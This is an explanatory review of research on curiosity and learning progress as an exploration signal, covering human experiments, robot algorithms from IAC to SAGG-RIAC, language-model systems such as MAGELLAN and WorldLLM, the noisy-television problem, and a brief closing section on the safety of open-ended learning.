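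The evidence for a basis in the brain was equally tentative. Dopamine cells in the midbrain appear to signal errors in predicting rewards such as food. Kaplan and Oudeyer cite work suggesting that these cells may also respond to novelty and to prediction errors unrelated to reward. They also cite the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's proposal that a "SEEKING" system in the brain drives exploration. But they acknowledge a wide gap between such findings and the psychology of intrinsic motivation. A prediction-error signal would not be enough on its own, because the brain would also have to track how the error changes within each activity.

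### Do people follow learning progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, including Oudeyer, tested the idea directly with 382 people online. On each trial, a participant chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third the food depended on both. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

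After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants chose freely for 250 trials. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all the families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only to choose whatever they liked.

On average, participants' choices do not look like a search for learning progress. The group expecting a test spent 37 per cent of its trials on the random family, compared with the 25 per cent an even split would give. The other group spent 33 per cent on the easiest family and 23 per cent on the random one. The evidence that learning progress influenced choices comes from statistical models, the best-fitting of which included both a person's recent success rate and the change in that rate. Ten and colleagues conclude that people used their success rate to avoid easy activities, while their sensitivity to progress steered them away from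 the unlearnable one.

On this evidence, learning progress is one influence on people's choices, and it competes with an attraction to difficulty that can lead them to waste time on noise. The experiment manipulated difficulty and instructions but not progress itself, so it cannot show that progress caused the choices. The participants also received four ready-made activities and immediate feedback, so they did not have to sort their experience into categories as IAC does.

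Ten and colleagues also found that people who tended to choose activities of intermediate difficulty learned the most. Of the 186 participants who were not told to learn, 52 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that people choose goals partly by "latent" progress, which they estimate from what they know about their actions and surroundings before their performance has visibly changed. IAC, by contrast, calculates progress in a region only from errors the robot has already made there.

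Novelty is the main rival to learning progress as an explanation. In a Dutch experiment, 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters at any time. The hiding places followed predictable but noisy patterns. Both learning progress and novelty guided the children's choices. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that novelty best explained how people explored. Their participants had to make several unrewarded decisions to reach an external reward in a partly random environment, and people may well explore differently when seeking a reward than in free play.

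*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, an open-ended game world. It relates their behaviour to three quantities, which are roughly how varied a player's experience is (entropy), how much the player learns about the world (information gain) and how much control the player has over what happens next (empowerment). Only entropy and empowerment consistently rose with people's progress in exploring. An earlier version of the study, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, had found a consistent correlation for information gain as well. Information gain is the closest of the three to learning progress, so the later result is some evidence against the Sony group's hypothesis. Neither version tested the hypothesis directly, because neither measured how quickly each player's predictions were improving.

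## Later AI research on exploration and self-chosen goals

Engineers can use learning progress whether or not it guides people. Oudeyer's group at Inria has continued to develop the idea, and researchers elsewhere have used it to decide what a machine should train on next. The best-known curiosity methods in deep learning belong to the same tradition but draw less on the Sony work. They reward prediction error, which Oudeyer and Kaplan argued against in their Sony papers.

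### From choosing actions to choosing goals

Oudeyer's page *Active learning and artificial curiosity* lists seven algorithms that followed IAC. The first, R-IAC, fixed two faults that Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) found in how IAC used its regions. IAC always chose the region with the most progress, so after splitting a uniformly interesting region in two, it tended to explore only one half. It also kept splitting regions and measured progress only in the smallest ones, which narrowed the robot's attention to ever smaller parts of the sensorimotor space.

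R-IAC picks regions at random, with a probability that rises with their learning progress, so two similar halves of a divided region get similar attention. It keeps measuring progress in a region after dividing it and can return to exploring the whole region. It splits each region at the point where learning progress differs most between the two sides, whereas IAC ignored progress when splitting. In about a tenth of its choices, it picks a region for its progress and then, as in error-seeking, tries the action there with the largest expected error.

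Baranes and Oudeyer tested this on a simulated robot with two arms of two joints each. A camera at the end of one arm could see the other hand, a blank wall, or a window with clouds drifting at random. Over 30 simulations of 100,000 actions each, the robot using R-IAC spent about three times as long as the others with its camera near the hand, the only thing in view that it could usefully learn to predict. IAC did only slightly better than random choice, a much smaller lead than in the room with the sound-activated toy. Here the hand came into view only for certain combinations of four joint angles, which are hard to separate with cuts along one dimension at a time.

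Even with better regions, these methods scaled poorly. To compare learning progress across regions, a robot has to visit each of them many times, and the number of possible regions multiplies with every added dimension. With only two cells along each dimension, ten dimensions give 1,024 cells and 24 give nearly 17 million. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, put the practical limit for such methods at nine or ten control dimensions. They also pointed out that these methods waste effort, because a robot with many joints can produce the same result in many ways, and a robot that explores to improve its predictions will study all of them. For example, it may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful.

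They therefore had the robot choose results instead of movements. In their new algorithm, SAGG-RIAC, the robot sets itself a goal, such as a position for its hand, tries to reach it, and scores the attempt. For an arm the score, called competence, was:

competence = −(final distance from the goal) / (starting distance from the goal)

It is 0 for a hand that arrives exactly and −1 for one that gets no closer. The algorithm divides the space of goals into regions, as IAC divided the sensorimotor space, and computes how interesting each region is from the last ζ goals the robot tried there:

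interest = |sum of competence over the older half − sum over the newer half| / ζ

Because interest depends on the absolute value of the change in competence, a fall attracts the robot as much as a rise. If a joint breaks, the robot tries again to reach goals it used to reach. Typically it draws 70 per cent of its goals from regions chosen for their interest and 20 per cent from anywhere. For the remaining 10 per cent, it chooses an interesting region and tries a goal close to the one it did worst on there.

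One test used a simulated arm with 15 joints. Learning how every small joint movement shifts the hand from every posture is a problem with 30 input dimensions, but the goals had only two because the hand moved in a plane. The arm could reach less than a ninth of the area from which the algorithm picked goals, and the algorithm had to find out where that reach ended. During a run of 30,000 small movements, it first chose goals near the arm's resting position, then for a while chose almost only impossible ones. Some large regions contained a small reachable part, so their average competence started high and fell as the robot tried the rest, and the formula counted that fall as interesting. Trying impossible goals used up attempts, but it also led the algorithm to separate reachable from unreachable areas.

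Baranes and Oudeyer report that choosing goals by competence progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random, and more efficient than several standard ways of exploring movements directly. However, the method works only if the space of goals has few dimensions, and someone has to supply that space. The arm's designers, for example, had decided in advance to define goals as positions of its hand.

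### Goals in words

The group later called such learners autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Luc Steels, the founder of the Paris laboratory, had already used the term in his 2004 paper *The Autotelic Principle*. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Cédric Colas and colleagues, defines autotelic agents as those that generate their own goals and learning signals. In the usual design, one learned controller receives the goal as an input, so practice on one goal can help with others.

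Language allows for far more varied goals than coordinates do. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes IMAGINE, a 2020 system in which a partner describes what the agent has just done. The agent treats these descriptions as goals and recombines their parts into new ones, such as "grasp red cat". But goals expressed as sentences can't be divided into regions along axes, so the earlier problem of deciding which situations count as similar becomes harder.

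*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate an agent's chance of achieving a given goal. The researchers train this estimator on the agent's recent successes and failures, and keep older versions of it. They measure learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one. Because the model comes to represent related goals in similar ways, practice with one plant also changes the estimates for other plants, and nobody has to sort the goals into groups.

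Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text game in which the agent could pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. The researchers compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, tracking progress on each goal separately, and tracking progress on groups of goals that experts had defined. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time in every category. The method with expert groups learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which it could easily avoid.

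MAGELLAN could also estimate the agent's success on goals it had never tried. On a scale from 0 to 1, these estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 with separate records, which start from zero for every new goal.

Learning progress did worse in a second system from the group, *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025). A language model tries to predict what happens next in a similar game. A second copy of the model writes hypotheses about the rules in plain English, which go into the first copy's prompt, and the system tends to keep new hypotheses that improve the predictions. A small separate network chooses the actions in the game and so determines what evidence is available. Levy and colleagues trained this network with different curiosity rewards and scored the predictions over the whole run, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and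 0 is no better than having no hypotheses.

| Reward for the acting network | Growing plants | Growing small herbivores | Growing large herbivores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Learning progress on each single event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| None (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Prediction error performed best, and learning progress on single events did worse than acting at random. Averaging progress by type of event helped, as the Sony group would have expected, but people had defined the types. This method's lead over random actions was also small compared with the variation between runs.

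Levy and colleagues attributed the failure to the way this system learns. Its predictions change only when it accepts a new set of hypotheses, and the share it accepted fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Between these rare changes there was no progress to reward, so the acting network began to behave randomly. IAC's predictors, by contrast, improved a little with every example. The game also favoured agents that seek prediction errors. Its rules involve no chance, and its most complicated events take longer sentences to describe, which makes them harder for a language model to predict. Seeking errors therefore led an agent to the events worth learning. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to hold in more complex worlds.

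### Learning progress as a training schedule

Outside the group, researchers have mostly used learning progress to order training tasks that people have already written. In 2017, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a program that measured how quickly a neural network was improving on each of several tasks and gave it more of the tasks where it was improving fastest. This halved the training time in some cases. In 2021, Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used learning progress to choose tasks for an agent learning to obtain items in the video game Minecraft, measuring progress as the change in the agent's success rate.

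When the list of tasks grows very long, a learner can make real progress on endless trivial variations of the same task. OMNI, a 2023 system by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, addresses this problem. It uses learning progress to filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard, then uses a language model to predict which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting, and trains on those.

Gaven and colleagues object to how much testing the Minecraft system and OMNI need, since both measure progress by regularly retesting the agent on every task. Testing each of their own 25,000 goals once would take a twentieth as many attempts as the whole training run, and one attempt gives little information about a success rate.

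How much of this outside work goes back to Sony is unclear, because Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding progress first. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes learning progress the central reward in a research agenda for agents with limited energy and computing power. He cites both Schmidhuber and the Sony work, but calls his formula "Schmidhuber-style". The formula compares an older and a newer version of the predictor on the same stretch of experience, and does not use IAC's regions.

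### Prediction error and the noisy television

Deep learning researchers revived curiosity as a reward in the late 2010s, largely for video games in which points are rare. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) trained a network to infer which action an agent had taken from the images before and after a step. They rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the features this network used, rather than every pixel. Leaves moving in the wind do not help identify the action, so they should not affect the reward.

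This filter fails if the agent can trigger the noise. Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues showed this in 2018 by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent a button that changed the channel at random. The agent became much slower to find its way through the maze. The Sony group had made the same argument about random noise, using unlearnable sounds instead of a screen.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the problem an exact form. If the predictor makes the best possible use of its experience, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then on average:

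reward for prediction error = information gained about the environment + randomness of the outcome

If a television shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step, the first term is zero once the agent knows these probabilities. The second term stays at 4 bits per step, so the agent always has a reason to keep watching.

Burda and other colleagues tried a different solution in the same year, called random network distillation. They rewarded the agent when one neural network failed to predict another's output for the current image. The second network had fixed random weights, so its output depended only on the image. The first network could therefore learn to predict it, and the error shrank as an image became familiar. The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game on which most earlier learners had done poorly. But it rewards novelty rather than learning progress, so a screen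 that keeps producing new images can still distract the agent.

### Can a language model be curious?

Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from getting stuck on the television, but it takes a lot of computation with large networks, because the system must retrain its predictor after each new observation to see whether it has improved. Elmoznino and colleagues at Google asked whether in-context learning could replace the retraining. In-context learning is the ability of language models and similar networks to adapt their predictions to examples in their input while their weights stay fixed.

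Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, for a model that learns only from its input, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions matches the true information gain in every environment. The classic measure is how much better the model would have predicted an event if it had already learned from it, which in general cannot be calculated from such a model's ordinary predictions. The researchers therefore propose hiding an observation from the model and using as the reward how much worse it then predicts everything that follows. But seeing where a ball is now helps to predict where it will be next, even if the model has already learned how balls move, and this reward wrongly counts that help as learning.

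Some of these rewards do better when results depend only on the agent's current action and not on the state left by earlier ones, as in a series of separate experiments. They then approach the true information gain as the series gets longer, and agents trained on them explored optimally in controlled tests. The AIBO's play mat roughly met this condition because the toys came to rest after every action, but a robot that walks around or an agent that edits a shared set of files does not. The proofs also assume a model that has learned to predict perfectly across a known family of environments.

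In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to how the field uses the word "curiosity". They argue that current language-model agents "explore stochastically", meaning that developers vary the agents' answers by adding randomness or searching through many alternatives, while the function that produces the answers stays the same. Some methods described as curious compute their reward from how unusual the model rates its own text, which may have nothing to do with the world.

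Amayuelas and colleagues set out four conditions for a curious agent: it must predict how its environment responds to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for the improvement it expects, and retain what it has learned beyond the current input. An open-ended agent must also decide for itself what to investigate. IAC meets the first four conditions on a small scale, so the 2004 robot dog was curious in a sense that many far more capable agents are not. The sharp line between sampling and learning is open to dispute. Elmoznino and colleagues treat in-context adaptation as a form of learning, and Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether it could meet part of their definition.

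A capable agent may not need a progress signal to keep busy. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each alone, on a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents had no task and could move, jump, and carry or throw objects. Their sessions restarted each hour, but they kept their written notes. They climbed hills, built towers, made pictures from blocks, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments on the island's physics.

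The agents also learned from their experience. On four tasks set afterwards, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, they generally did better than newcomers. Deleting the notes on a technique lowered performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved performance.

Unlike the AIBO, which started from nothing, these agents began with a language model's knowledge of towers and bowling, and a file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. It is therefore unclear from the main runs whether the agents tended to explore anyway or were following the description. Cloos and colleagues addressed this question with five further runs without the file. Some agents also settled into routines. One spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures, never learned the combination of moves needed to climb, and never got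 onto a raised platform. It might have gone elsewhere if guided by a measure of learning progress, but nobody has tested this on the island.

### Safety when agents choose their own goals

Some of the island agents found an effective technique that the simulator's designers did not know was possible. Researchers hope open-ended learning will produce such surprises, but the surprises are also why it raises safety concerns. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between creativity and control in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). Open-ended systems are valuable because people cannot foresee what they will invent, but this also makes it hard to check in advance that the results will be safe. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that such systems are harder to predict, control and align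 with what people want.

In their 2007 paper, Oudeyer and colleagues give a much narrower warning that an error-seeking robot may damage itself by ramming a wall. Rewarding learning progress removes that incentive but does not address the later concern, because learning a harmful skill can earn as much reward as learning a harmless one. Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN only with a small model in a text game, and they recommend against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.
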